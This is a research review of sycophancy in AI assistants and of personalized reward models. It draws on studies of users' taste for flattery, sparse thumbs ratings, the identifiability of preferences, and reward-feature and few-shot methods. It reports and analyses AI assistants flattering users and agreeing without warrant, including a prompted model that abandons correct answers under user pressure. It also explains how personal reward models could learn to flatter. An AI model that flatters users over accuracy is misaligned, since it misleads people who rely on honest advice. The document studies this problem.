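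But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so the participants may have disliked disapproval more than they liked endorsement. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as quiet approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by having a second language model remove any leftover validation from a neutral assistant's replies. The flattering and neutral assistants had identical instructions about tone. After discussing a personal problem, 391 participants rated the flattering assistant about half a standard deviation higher for emotional support and nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation higher for recognizing their strengths. They rated the two about equally for practical information. People evidently like endorsement for its own sake,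 at least when discussing a personal problem.

More flattery does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions with one version. On five-point scales, participants rated a version that put accuracy before agreement 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction than the ordinary model. But they rated the two versions told to flatter no higher than the ordinary one. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to factual questions, the more extreme of these two finished with the right answer only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model.

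The ordinary model already matched users' stated views on 72% to 80% of test questions, so approval may level off at about the level of agreement people get by default. If so, adding more flattery would do little to raise a typical user's ratings, and a system that learned from ratings would matter mainly for users who like flattery much more than most. The evidence for this plateau is thin, because a study with about 50 people per version could easily have missed a modest difference. Naveed and Fain also did not separate agreement from tone, so the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower for sounding cold.

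### Whether the taste belongs to the person

Tailored flattery depends on differences between people, but all these results are averages. The 50% figure for Community Alignment could mean that every annotator was indifferent to inappropriate agreement. It could equally mean that half of them chose the flattering reply 80% of the time and the other half chose it 20% of the time. A pooled reward model would learn nothing about flattery in either case, but in the second case a personal reward model would learn to flatter the annotators who usually chose the flattering reply.

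So far, questionnaires have not predicted who likes flattery more. Cheng and colleagues found that demographics, personality and attitudes to AI did not alter the effect of endorsement on the ratings. In the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, the effects of flattery were no stronger among people with agreeable personalities, weaker social ties or more prior trust in AI. Flattery is therefore unlikely to appeal only to the lonely or the credulous, but people may still differ in how much they like it, in ways that these questionnaires miss. Each of Cheng and colleagues' participants also used only one of the two kinds of assistant, so nobody could compare them.

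In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people each had short conversations about a personal situation with three unlabeled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. Most people (54.6%) chose the flattering assistant, well above the third expected by chance, but 45.4% preferred one of the others. People who chose the flattering assistant were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

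Those reasons suggest that people want different things from advice, as do online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions it analyzed. Some users lost motivation after realizing that their confidence was based on flattery, while others valued the same behavior as an accessible form of therapy.

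However, one choice per person is not enough to tell a lasting preference from a passing one. If all 500 participants had been identical, each with a 54.6% chance of picking the flattering assistant on any given day, the totals would have looked the same.

For groups, the appeal of flattery seems to last. Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to an assigned assistant 12 times over three weeks, and those with the flattering assistant kept rating it as more understanding and helpful than the other groups rated theirs. But one thumbs up from an individual may not reflect a settled taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM, another dataset of human preferences, in which the same annotator scored the same reply to the same prompt twice, 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers searched for inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases can't be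 used to estimate how common they are, and the replies were not selected for flattery.

People's taste for agreement may also depend on the subject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that American annotators in Community Alignment favored agreement by 10.1 points when users had made invalid factual claims, but disfavored it by 14.2 points when users' views of themselves were open to dispute. However, the second figure rests on only 89 original choices, and different annotators may have supplied the two sets of conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear difference between topics in how often people chose the flattering assistant, but all their topics were personal, such as relationships and habits.

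People may like some parts of flattery, such as an excited tone, and dislike others, such as obsequiousness. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides flattery into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots built to be sycophantic scored more than two standard deviations higher on uncritical agreement than chatbots built not to be, but less than half a standard deviation higher on excitement.

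The first premise therefore holds only in part. Many people reward unwarranted agreement in some situations, especially when they describe their own conflicts, but no study cited here shows that particular people do so consistently.

### Whether any dataset has enough ratings per person

Two of the datasets come close to what is needed, because in both the same person writes the prompts and judges the replies. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators, according to *MixDPO* (2026), and its 1–100 scores show how much better one reply is than another. But some PRISM conversations are about values and controversies, where it is hard to say when agreement becomes excessive. Community Alignment is larger, with 3,603 annotators. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249.

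Community Alignment has too few conversations per annotator to classify individuals by whether they reward flattery. The median annotator had 26. If each of those contained a claim and one choice among four replies, comparing the chosen reply with the other three would give 78 pairs. Only about 13% of pairs in the dataset differed in inappropriate agreement, which leaves about 10. Choosing the flattering reply in seven of those 10 would be weak evidence of a preference, because someone with no preference would do so at least that often about 17% of the time. The real number of usable pairs is even lower, because only 10,964 of the examples that Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled contained a claim, or about one in five if they drew the full 50,000. At that rate, the median annotator would supply about two usable pairs and the busiest about 20.

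Two pairs per person could still show how much people differ, as long as the pairs came from separate conversations. If everyone were indifferent to flattery, an annotator's two choices would match half the time, both flattering or both not. If half the annotators chose flattery 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the choices would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With thousands of annotators, a researcher could easily tell these cases apart without knowing which group any one person belonged to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report margins by dataset, type of claim, openness and country, but not how often an annotator's two choices match.

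A low rate of matching would be harder to interpret, because the same person might want agreement about her marriage and criticism of her code. To check whether this explains a low rate, researchers would need to give each person several dozen conflict pairs on different subjects and repeat some a few weeks later.

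## What a handful of ratings can and cannot show

Several dozen conflict pairs per person would be enough to identify who rewards flattery, but ordinary users leave far fewer ratings, so an assistant trying to learn one person's taste usually has to work from a few clicks. The second premise of the argument depends on what a system can justifiably infer from so little data and what it will infer without enough evidence.

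### How few ratings people give

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports how often developers at Google rated an internal coding assistant's replies. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%, with a thumbs up or down. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the developers gave none. At the average rate, a developer would need more than three years to give ten ratings.

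The study left out people who had made ten requests or fewer, so the typical employee may have rated even less. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers having little reason to interrupt their work, so people chatting at home may give ratings more often.

Comparisons are scarce too. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 13,383 people, about 2.5 each. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, and then only comparisons that seemed to depend on personal taste and on which a panel of language models disagreed. That left 131 people with a median of seven comparisons. In PRISM, the median was 22, but many of these overlap because Ryan and colleagues paired all the replies that a person had scored in one turn, so scores for four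 replies produce six comparisons.

Research on personalization often assumes more data than a handful of ratings. When Dong and colleagues tested how well reward models adapt to new users with limited data, the smallest amount they tried was 30 comparisons per person.

A company could collect more evidence by reading users' reactions in their own words. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the developers' follow-up messages as positive, neutral or negative. About 8% of all messages contained a reaction, or about eight per developer. Roughly seven in eight reactions were negative, perhaps because users have to write again to get a bad answer fixed but needn't reply to a good one. In a sample, the labels matched human judgment 75% of the time. Even a correct label may cover a mixed reaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example "Good answer could you please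 continue from 17 step", which contains both praise and a complaint. Only 5 of the 443 messages in that analysis fell into more than one category, but a user who clicks a thumb can't record a mixed reaction at all.

### Noise and selective rating

Individual ratings are not fully reliable, so a few might not be enough. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original PRISM study. In each of four trials, participants talked with four unnamed models side by side, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and ranked the models. They ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of trials, even though they gave both judgments in one sitting. Random choices would have matched 25% of the time, so the ratings were still informative. Behavior was a worse guide, since the model people wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated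 favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time.

Some of this inconsistency probably arose because the models were hard to tell apart. Dong and colleagues note that people choose less consistently when the replies are similar or when they don't feel strongly about the subject. They suspect that human consistency doesn't exceed 0.9, the top of the 0.7 to 0.9 range that survey designers hope for, though nobody can measure it properly in a dataset where no question is repeated.

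General preferences seem to last longer. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of ideal AI behavior they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, endorsing one's own old statement is easy, and a person can sincerely want honest criticism in general but still give a thumbs down to a particular honest criticism.

Kirk and colleagues also compared a model tuned to each participant's own PRISM ratings with one tuned to everyone's ratings. Participants rated the personal version only about 1.5 points higher out of 100. PRISM had collected an average of about 46 ratings per person, far more than Google's developers gave. The trial can't show whether people's tastes were similar or 46 noisy ratings were too few to show how they differed.

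People also choose when to rate. *Who's in Charge?* warns in an appendix that Claude users who give thumbs ratings are self-selected and may be more likely to rate replies that were notably helpful or bad. Suppose a man likes 90 of 100 replies, and rates 2% of the ones he likes and 30% of the ones he dislikes. He will give about two thumbs up and three thumbs down, so most of his ratings will be negative even though he liked most of the replies.

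His choice of which answers to rate could distort his apparent taste for praise in the same way. If he mostly rates answers after family quarrels, when he wants comfort, the system learns what he likes at those times and may apply it to questions about his business plan. More ratings would not help if he kept the same habit.

Some users may exaggerate their ratings on purpose. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, note that people in online rating systems sometimes give extreme scores to pull the overall result towards their view. A personal reward model removes that motive because there is no overall result to influence. But a user might still give a decent reply a thumbs down, hoping to train his assistant faster.

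### Why a thumb tells less than a comparison

Before a user gives a thumbs up, a reply has to be good enough by her own standard. Call that standard her threshold, τ. If r is her reward for the reply, the chance that she approves when she rates it is

P(up) = σ(r − τ)

The system is given neither the reply's value to the user (r) nor the user's threshold for a thumbs up (τ). A reply worth 1 to a user with a threshold of 0 has a 73% chance of a thumbs up. A reply worth 3 to a user with a threshold of 2 has the same chance, because the second user values the reply more but is harder to please.

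A comparison removes the threshold. The user applies the same standard to both replies, so it drops out of the difference in rewards on which her choice depends:

(r(A) − τ) − (r(B) − τ) = r(A) − r(B)

A system that ignores the threshold can mistake leniency for a love of praise. Suppose a novelist has a threshold of −2, so she approves of almost anything. Her assistant has praised five of her chapters, and she has given all five replies a thumbs up. Even if each reply was worth 0 to her, she would approve of it with probability σ(2), or 0.88, and would approve of all five 53% of the time. If the system assumes that her threshold is 0, it will calculate a chance of only 3%, infer that she valued the praise highly, and perhaps keep praising her. Having her rate some criticism could reveal the error, because she would probably approve of that too.

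Five ratings are too few for the system to estimate how good a reply must be before a user approves it, especially if her standard rises when she is tired or when the subject matters more to her. With many ratings of varied replies, the system could estimate that standard from how often she approves overall.

A comparison shows which of two replies a user prefers, but not whether she finds either acceptable. A user's numerical scores for several replies to the same prompt show both, but such data is rare. According to *PEARL* (2026), which compares datasets for personalization research, PRISM is the only public dataset that combines such scores with a survey of the same user's preferences.

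### When the better reply is also the more agreeable one

Even a noiseless comparison doesn't show why the user preferred one reply to the other. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution, and observe that without further feedback it is hard to know whether the user chose a reply for its content or its presentation. Length is a common complication. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, every extra 100 characters in a model's opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. The replies that scored higher for sycophancy also tended to be longer. Kirk and colleagues had 8,473 conversations with which to separate these influences statistically, but a system with seven comparisons from one user has too little data to do so.

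A simple model shows what goes wrong. Suppose a user's reward for a reply is

r = a × quality + b × agreement

and the two replies in every pair differ by one unit on both. Some users have weights (a, b) of (2, 0), so they care only about quality. Others have weights of (0, 2) and care only about agreement. Let 10% of users be agreement seekers.

If one user rates eight pairs in which the better reply is also the more agreeable one, the ratings can't reveal which quality the user prefers. One such pair might set a correct "yes, your figures add up" against a mistaken objection. A quality seeker and an agreement seeker would each pick the first reply with probability σ(2), or 0.88, one because it is better and the other because it agrees. Any sequence of eight choices is therefore equally likely from either type, so the chance that this user is an agreement seeker remains 10%, as it would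 after eight hundred such pairs.

These pairs show only the sum a + b. Weights of (1, 1) fit them equally well, and a system may well settle on those, because many fitting methods penalize large weights and the usual penalty favors an even split. Suppose it does so for a quality seeker, then chooses between an honest reply and one with two more units of agreement and one less of quality. It picks the flattering reply, scoring it one point higher, although the user would score it two points lower and has never picked a worse reply for its agreeableness.

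### What more observation cannot settle

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that a related problem can persist however long someone watches a user. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed but unknown chance of success. He learns from the outcomes and chooses by Thompson sampling. Before each choice, he draws a plausible success rate for every option from his current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. An observer sees his choices but not the outcomes or how he perceived them.

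The user may misperceive outcomes at a constant rate. He registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an option that works 60% of the time appears to the user to work 51% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really had the success rates he perceives would have the same experiences, form the same beliefs and make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the observer can't distinguish the two. An observer who began by thinking there was a 50% chance of bias would still think so after any number of choices, and in simulations of up to 800 choices, trained classifiers did no better than chance. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the misperception even reverses the order of the options, so that the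 worst looks best to the user, and the observer still can't detect the bias from his choices.

The proof assumes that both users start with the same beliefs, follow the same rule for choosing, and see only success or failure. It also requires the misperception to be constant, but confirmation bias varies because people discount bad news more when they are surer of themselves. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone.

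They do prove two other results about confirmation bias. If the user's initial beliefs about the alternatives meet a certain condition, there is some chance that he will stick with a worse option forever. And if he is already confident enough in an option, an observer who can make it fail repeatedly can expose the bias, because an unbiased user would give up on it. This took 16 to 27 rounds in simulations. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

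Their theorem concerns people who misjudge how things turned out, not people who enjoy agreement, and their observer sees no ratings, so it doesn't prove that ratings can never reveal a taste for flattery. But the eight pairs above present the same problem. If two explanations predict the same choices, more of those choices can't distinguish them. An observer needs a situation in which the explanations predict different choices. For flattery, a conflict pair provides one without deception, since both replies are genuine and the user is free to choose.

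### Two clicks for the agreeable reply

In a conflict pair, a quality seeker picks the agreeable reply with probability σ(−2), or 0.12, and an agreement seeker picks it with probability 0.88. Each such choice therefore multiplies the odds that the user is an agreement seeker by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e², or about 7.4. Two such choices multiply the odds by e⁴, or about 55. The odds were 1 to 9 before the two clicks and are about 6 to 1 after them, a probability of 86%.

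| Conflict pairs, all decided for the agreeable reply | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the user seeks agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 2 | 55 | 86% |
| 3 | 403 | 98% |

The system will still be wrong about some people. Among 1,000 users, 900 are quality seekers, and about 13 of them will pick the agreeable reply twice by chance. About 78 of the 100 agreement seekers will also pick it twice. If the system classifies all 91 of these users as agreement seekers, it will be wrong about 13 of them, or about 14%, and it will miss the other 22 agreement seekers.

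The 86% depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 1% of users were agreement seekers, the same two clicks would raise the probability to 36%. If everyone's choices were noisier, with weights of 1 instead of 2, the result would be 45%. The calculation also treats the clicks as independent, but two clicks during one conversation about a divorce are closer to one piece of evidence than two. A system can make up for some missing data by using data from other users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to predict about 70% of artificial raters' choices from ten comparisons each.

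A system may not get even two conflict pairs. The median Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' study made seven comparisons. If about 13% of those were conflict pairs, as in Community Alignment, the system would see about one, and a cautious system would conclude almost nothing from it. The second premise of the argument therefore holds only if the user happens to make the right few choices or the system acts on weak evidence, for instance by splitting credit between quality and agreement without grounds.

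### Flattery by mistake and flattery by accurate reading

The system has correctly inferred that the 78 agreement seekers reward agreement, but has wrongly inferred the same about the 13 quality seekers. Both groups may therefore receive the same flattering replies, and these count as tailored flattery in both cases.

More ratings can nearly eliminate mistaken flattery while increasing the total number of people flattered. Suppose each of the 1,000 users now judges ten conflict pairs, and the system classifies anyone who picks the agreeable reply at least six times as an agreement seeker. Fewer than one of the 900 quality seekers will meet that standard by chance, but nearly all of the 100 agreement seekers will. The number of people the system flatters rises from 91 to about 100 because it now also identifies the 22 agreement seekers it had missed.

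An assistant with few ratings thus tends to flatter a user because it has misread their preferences. More ratings can correct this only if they include conflict pairs, and the assistant will still flatter users who do prefer agreement. At the rate in Community Alignment, a user would have to make about 77 comparisons to supply ten conflict pairs. The pairs should also cover different subjects, since a user who prefers agreement on one may not prefer it on another.

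A developer can reduce mistakes about what a user wants by making the system wait for stronger evidence before it departs from its default behavior. But if the user does want agreement, waiting only delays the flattery. To prevent it, the developer would have to stop the system from giving such users everything they reward.

Later ratings are also more likely to curb flattery of a quality seeker than of an agreement seeker. A quality seeker will probably dislike empty praise, and a thumbs down would give the system a chance to correct itself, though a person who rates 0.6% of replies may take a long time to give one. An agreement seeker will probably approve of the same praise, and each thumbs up will raise the system's confidence in its model of her.

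## How a reward model is fitted to one person

The simplest way to learn one person's taste is to train a reward model only on that person's comparisons. This works well with plenty of data. Dong and colleagues trained a separate model for each user, and this method came second in accuracy among the eight they compared. But on one of their datasets, each model could learn from 100,000 comparisons by a single simulated user, while the median Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' study had made seven.

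If a user has made only seven comparisons, a model with billions of adjustable weights can fit all seven choices in countless ways that give different predictions for an eighth. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *One Adapts to Any* that this overfitting is why separate models for each user fail when feedback is sparse. Training separate models can also take too many resources. Barreto and colleagues judged it infeasible to retrain all the weights of even a small model, with 2 billion weights, for each of 500 users.

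The alternatives split the model into a large part that learns from all users and a small part specific to each user. In the earlier business plan example, a pooled reward model pleases only the 70 users in 100 who chose the praise, while a perfect personal model would please all 100. But the personal model would still show the praise to the 70 who liked it, even though the plan omits staff costs, and the usual measure of accuracy would count each of those replies as a success.

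### How much strangers can teach the system

Barreto and colleagues worked out how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to people it has never met. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs of replies. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's average loss on those judgments and its average loss on the whole population is at most

(1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm (A/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

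The loss is scaled from 0 to 1. A is how much the loss varies across one rater's judgments, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. Recruiting more raters shrinks the whole expression, while collecting more judgments from each rater shrinks only the A term.

Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 comparisons, and A, B and δ are all 0.05. If 100 people make 100 comparisons each, the bound is about 0.075. If 10,000 people make one each, it is about 0.009. Even with unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people, the bound would fall only to about 0.074, because the developer would still know little about anyone else.

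A developer therefore has good reason to learn the shared part of the model from many people who each contribute a little data. The individual part needs more data from each person, because one comparison can't determine anyone's personal weights.

### Reward features, step by step

The method of Barreto and colleagues describes each reply by a short list of numbers, called reward features, and each person by how much they care about each number. The reward of reply y to prompt x for user h is

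r(x, y, h) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

The features φ are the same for everybody, but each user has their own weights w. A positive weight means the user likes the feature, and a negative weight means they dislike it. The system finds the features during training, without anyone choosing or naming them.

Training uses comparisons from many raters, each labeled with an anonymous rater number. The developer takes a language model, replaces its last layer with d outputs, one for each feature, and adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together to minimize

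− Σ log σ( w_h · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the reply the rater chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. This is the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, except that each rater has their own weights. If one rater keeps choosing long replies and another keeps rejecting them, the system can lower the loss by devoting a feature to length and giving the two raters opposite weights. A pooled model would see contradictory votes and learn nothing about length.

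For a new user, the developer freezes the features and minimizes the same loss over that user's weights alone. This is logistic regression with d unknowns instead of billions, and it has no suboptimal local minima.

Suppose a reward model uses two features, which happen to measure how specific a reply is and how much it praises. A novelist's weights start at (0, 0). She chooses a reply that is 0.5 units less specific than its rival and contains 1 more unit of praise. The model had given her choice a probability of 0.5, so a step of size 1 moves her weights by (1 − 0.5) × (−0.5, 1), to (−0.25, 0.5). For her next chapter, the system compares a vague, admiring reply with one that is 1 unit more specific and 1 unit less admiring. The vague reply scores 0.75 higher, so the system predicts that she will prefer it with probability 0.68. After one choice, the weights imply both that she likes praise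 and that she dislikes specific comments, although only one of these may be true.

The personal weights can then guide the assistant in several ways. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues used them to pick the highest-scoring of up to 40 replies that other models had already written.

### How many comparisons the method needs

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated users whose choices depended on 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as its length, its share of adverbs and the share of its words that also appeared in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each property. The system had no access to these properties and had to learn its own features, 32 in the version described below. A pooled model, which did not use the user's identity, correctly predicted 62.6% of these users' choices.

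| Comparisons from the new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Barreto and colleagues report that a personal model fitted to even one comparison predicted better than chance. With five or fewer comparisons, though, it predicted worse than the pooled model. It began to outperform the pooled model somewhere between five and ten comparisons, and most of the gain had come by 30.

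These users were also far easier to learn than people because they never contradicted themselves, got tired or applied a harsher standard to one reply than to another. Even so, with 32 weights and ten comparisons, many different sets of weights fit a user's choices perfectly, so something other than the data must determine which set is used.

The result shows why the features must come from data that distinguishes between raters. When Barreto and colleagues took a finished pooled model and fitted only its last layer to each new user, ten comparisons raised accuracy from 62.6% to just 62.9%. The pooled model had already averaged away the differences between raters that personalization depends on. A more flexible alternative computed the features with a small neural network trained jointly with the users' weights. It reached about 55% accuracy at best with ten comparisons and only 57% with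 a hundred.

Another experiment used existing reward models in place of users. People's choices had shaped these models, so their preferences were closer to human ones, though each model reflected the preferences of many people. Given 50 comparisons from a model not used in training, reward features matched or clearly beat the pooled approach in most cases. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that the advantage would be larger with individual people.

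### Other ways to borrow

**User embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that the system learns to associate with one user and feeds into the reward model along with the prompt. In 2024, Xinyu Li, Zachary Lipton and Liu Leqi published a method that trains the model to predict each person's choices both from their own embedding and from a generic one. Training with the generic embedding keeps the model useful when it has no information about the user. Someone who joins after training gets the generic embedding and, if the system has a text about them, a second embedding computed from that text. Any personalization comes from that text until the developer trains on the newcomer's own choices. Dong and colleagues found this method the most accurate on all three of their datasets, up to 6% better than separate models, but only for users whose data was used in training.

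**Variational preference learning** (VPL) adapts to a new user from a handful of comparisons, without retraining. One network, the encoder, turns the user's choices into a hidden variable that summarizes their taste, and a second network scores replies given that variable. Poddar and colleagues, who developed VPL, tested it in 2024 with two to eight comparisons as input and reported 61.5% accuracy. The users were four simulated raters who each cared about only one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and who had also supplied the training data. Barreto and colleagues approximated this test with reward features and got 61.6%, so on this evidence the two methods are equally accurate for raters who are already in the training data.

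PAL, which Daiwei Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents a person's taste as an ideal point and scores a reply by how close it comes to that point. Each new user's point is a weighted average of a few prototypes learned from everybody. For example, a user might be 70% the prototype for people who want blunt criticism and 30% the one for people who want encouragement. PAL therefore has very few numbers to learn for each new user. But as Barreto and colleagues explain, it can't represent anyone whose taste lies outside the range of the prototypes. If every prototype rewards some undeserved agreement, no mixture of them will describe a user who wants none.

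**Few-shot preference optimization.** Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, do without a separate reward model. They put a user's past comparisons in the prompt and train the language model itself to favor the reply that this user would choose next. The reward is implicit in how far training has changed the probability of a reply:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy of it from before training, x is the whole prompt including the earlier comparisons, and β sets the scale. Training switches between many simulated people, so the model learns the general skill of inferring a person's taste from a few choices.

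That training seems to matter. Without it, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted simulated users' next choices no better than chance, even when Barreto and colleagues put ten comparisons in the prompt. The researchers suspect that the models did not use the examples and instead picked the reply they would have rated higher themselves.

Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model on over a million synthetic preferences. A language model then compared its replies with the original model's, judging from the point of view of simulated users who weren't included in the training. The trained model won 65.7% of the time with one comparison from the user, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. These are win rates for written replies, so they can't be compared with the accuracies above. Part of the gain didn't come from personalization. Another model, trained with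 the same objective but apparently without being shown the user's comparisons, won 72.4% of the time. If it wasn't shown them, personalization added nothing until the system had more than four comparisons, much as in Barreto and colleagues' experiment.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method on 50 real people, who first judged some pairs of replies and then chose between personalized and ordinary answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalized answers 68% of the time over the original model's answers, and 72% of the time over those of a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data. This is the best evidence here that a few choices can help an assistant please a real person. It is hard to reconcile with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which tuning to a participant's own ratings raised their scores by only about 1.5 points out of 100. The questions may explain the difference,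 because Singh and colleagues asked about topics such as hobbies and travel, where an introvert and a partygoer need different answers.

**Meta reward modeling**, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses the same weighted sum as reward features but concentrates on where a new user's weights should start. Training rehearses the arrival of a newcomer. The system takes a known user, splits their comparisons into two sets, and begins from a common starting point w₀. It adjusts the weights in a few steps on the first set:

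w ← w − α∇L(w; first set)

It then tests the adjusted weights on the second set and uses the errors to improve w₀ and the shared features. After many of these rounds, a system starting from w₀ needs only a few comparisons to get much closer to most people's tastes. Cai and colleagues also give extra weight in training to users whose choices the model predicts badly, so that it doesn't improve its average by neglecting people with unusual tastes. They report that the method consistently outperformed earlier ones on datasets of personal preferences.

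| Method | Comparisons per user | Result | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | 10 | 70.5% of choices predicted (pooled model 62.6%) | 500 simulated |
| Variational preference learning | 2–8 | 61.5% of choices predicted | 4 simulated, all seen in training |
| Few-shot preference optimization | 8 | Replies won 82.6% against the original model | Simulated, not seen in training |
| Few-shot preference optimization | A few | Replies won 68% against the original model | 50 real people |

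### Eight methods on the same data

Developers usually test a new method on data they choose themselves, which makes published results hard to compare. Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on the same three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users whose preferences about expertise, informativeness and style were designed to conflict. Personal-LLM uses eight reward models as users. In Reddit TL;DR, five real annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts.

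The gap between the best and worst methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. On Reddit TL;DR, where all five annotators agreed on about half of the pairs, nearly every method did about as well as the pooled model. The benefits and risks of personalization therefore depend mostly on how much people differ.

Dong and colleagues then ran tests on Personal-LLM with new users who had 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. Group preference optimization, which also learns from many users how to use a few examples, came close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on 100,000 comparisons. The simplest form of borrowing, reusing the model of the existing user with the most similar choices, was only marginally better than the pooled model. There were few existing users to choose from, however, so the closest match may not have been very similar.

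They also tested how personalization affects a reward model's other abilities. They started with a model that already ranked safe replies above unsafe ones and sound reasoning above unsound, and fine-tuned a copy for each user. On Reddit TL;DR, little changed. On the two synthetic datasets, the copies predicted their users' choices better but lost up to 20% on a standard test of safety and reasoning. The users hadn't shown a preference for unsafe replies or bad logic, but the fine-tuning overwrote abilities that their choices didn't exercise.

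This loss matters for flattery because a reward model's ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones helps limit undeserved praise. But Dong and colleagues measured how reward models rank replies, not how a finished assistant behaves. They also retrained whole models. Fitting reward features to a user changes only a short list of weights, so it can't erase what the shared part has learned, though those weights could still make the system ignore it.

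Dong and colleagues used Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from 2023, throughout their work, and at least one of their negative results seems tied to that choice. When they showed the model a user's three most relevant comparisons, its predictions were close to random guessing. They attribute this to the model's size, but Singh and colleagues got good results from a smaller, newer model after training it for the task. Neither Barreto and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues repeat the safety test in their main experiments. The 20% figure is a reason for caution about retraining a whole reward model for one person, but it isn't an estimate for the assistants of 2026.

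### Why better predictions need not mean better replies

Most of these results measure how often a reward model predicts which of two existing replies a user will choose. An assistant instead uses the model to find the highest-scoring reply among many, so the model's accuracy on that reply is what matters.

Suppose the assistant writes 40 replies to the novelist about her new chapter. Her personal reward model ranks 39 of them in the same order she would, but it gives the highest score to the one she would like least, which calls the chapter a masterpiece. The 40 replies form 780 pairs, and the model is wrong about only the 39 that include that reply. Its accuracy is therefore 95%, but it still picks the worst reply. A second model might get a quarter of all pairs wrong and still usually pick one of the better replies, if it confuses only replies of similar quality.

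A developer who chose between these models by accuracy would choose the wrong one. This risk is greatest when a kind of reply is rare in the test data, because errors on it hardly affect the score. Conflict pairs, for example, are rare. Only about 13% of pairs in Community Alignment differed in inappropriate agreement, so a model could get all of those wrong and still be about 87% accurate.

An accurate reward model can also choose replies well. When Barreto and colleagues had the personal and pooled models each pick from the same set of replies, the simulated users preferred the personal model's pick more often, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. But the simulated users judged the picks by the same 13 properties that had generated the training choices, and none of those properties concerned truth or merit. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by having people and a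 language model judge the finished replies. Their method tests whether users like the replies, so it is not a suitable test for flattery.

### Flattery by resemblance

When a user has made only ten comparisons and the model has 32 weights to set, the weights depend partly on data from other people. The system may therefore begin to flatter the user as a type of person before it has enough data to fit the individual.

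Suppose that 10% of all users seek agreement, as in the previous section, and that 20% like a warm, chatty style. Of those who like that style, 30% seek agreement, compared with 5% of everyone else. A new user picks the chattier reply several times, in pairs where both replies are equally honest. Once her choices establish that she likes the chatty style, the system should raise the probability that she seeks agreement from 10% to 30%, even though she has never chosen between a flattering reply and an honest one.

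The model's behavior also changes if it scores replies by averaging over what the user might be like. With the earlier weights of (2, 0) for people who care about quality and (0, 2) for those who care about agreement, the average weights are (1.8, 0.2) across all users and (1.4, 0.6) across those who like chatty replies. To make up for one lost unit of quality, a reply would need nine extra units of agreement under the first average but only about 2.3 under the average for users who like chatty replies.

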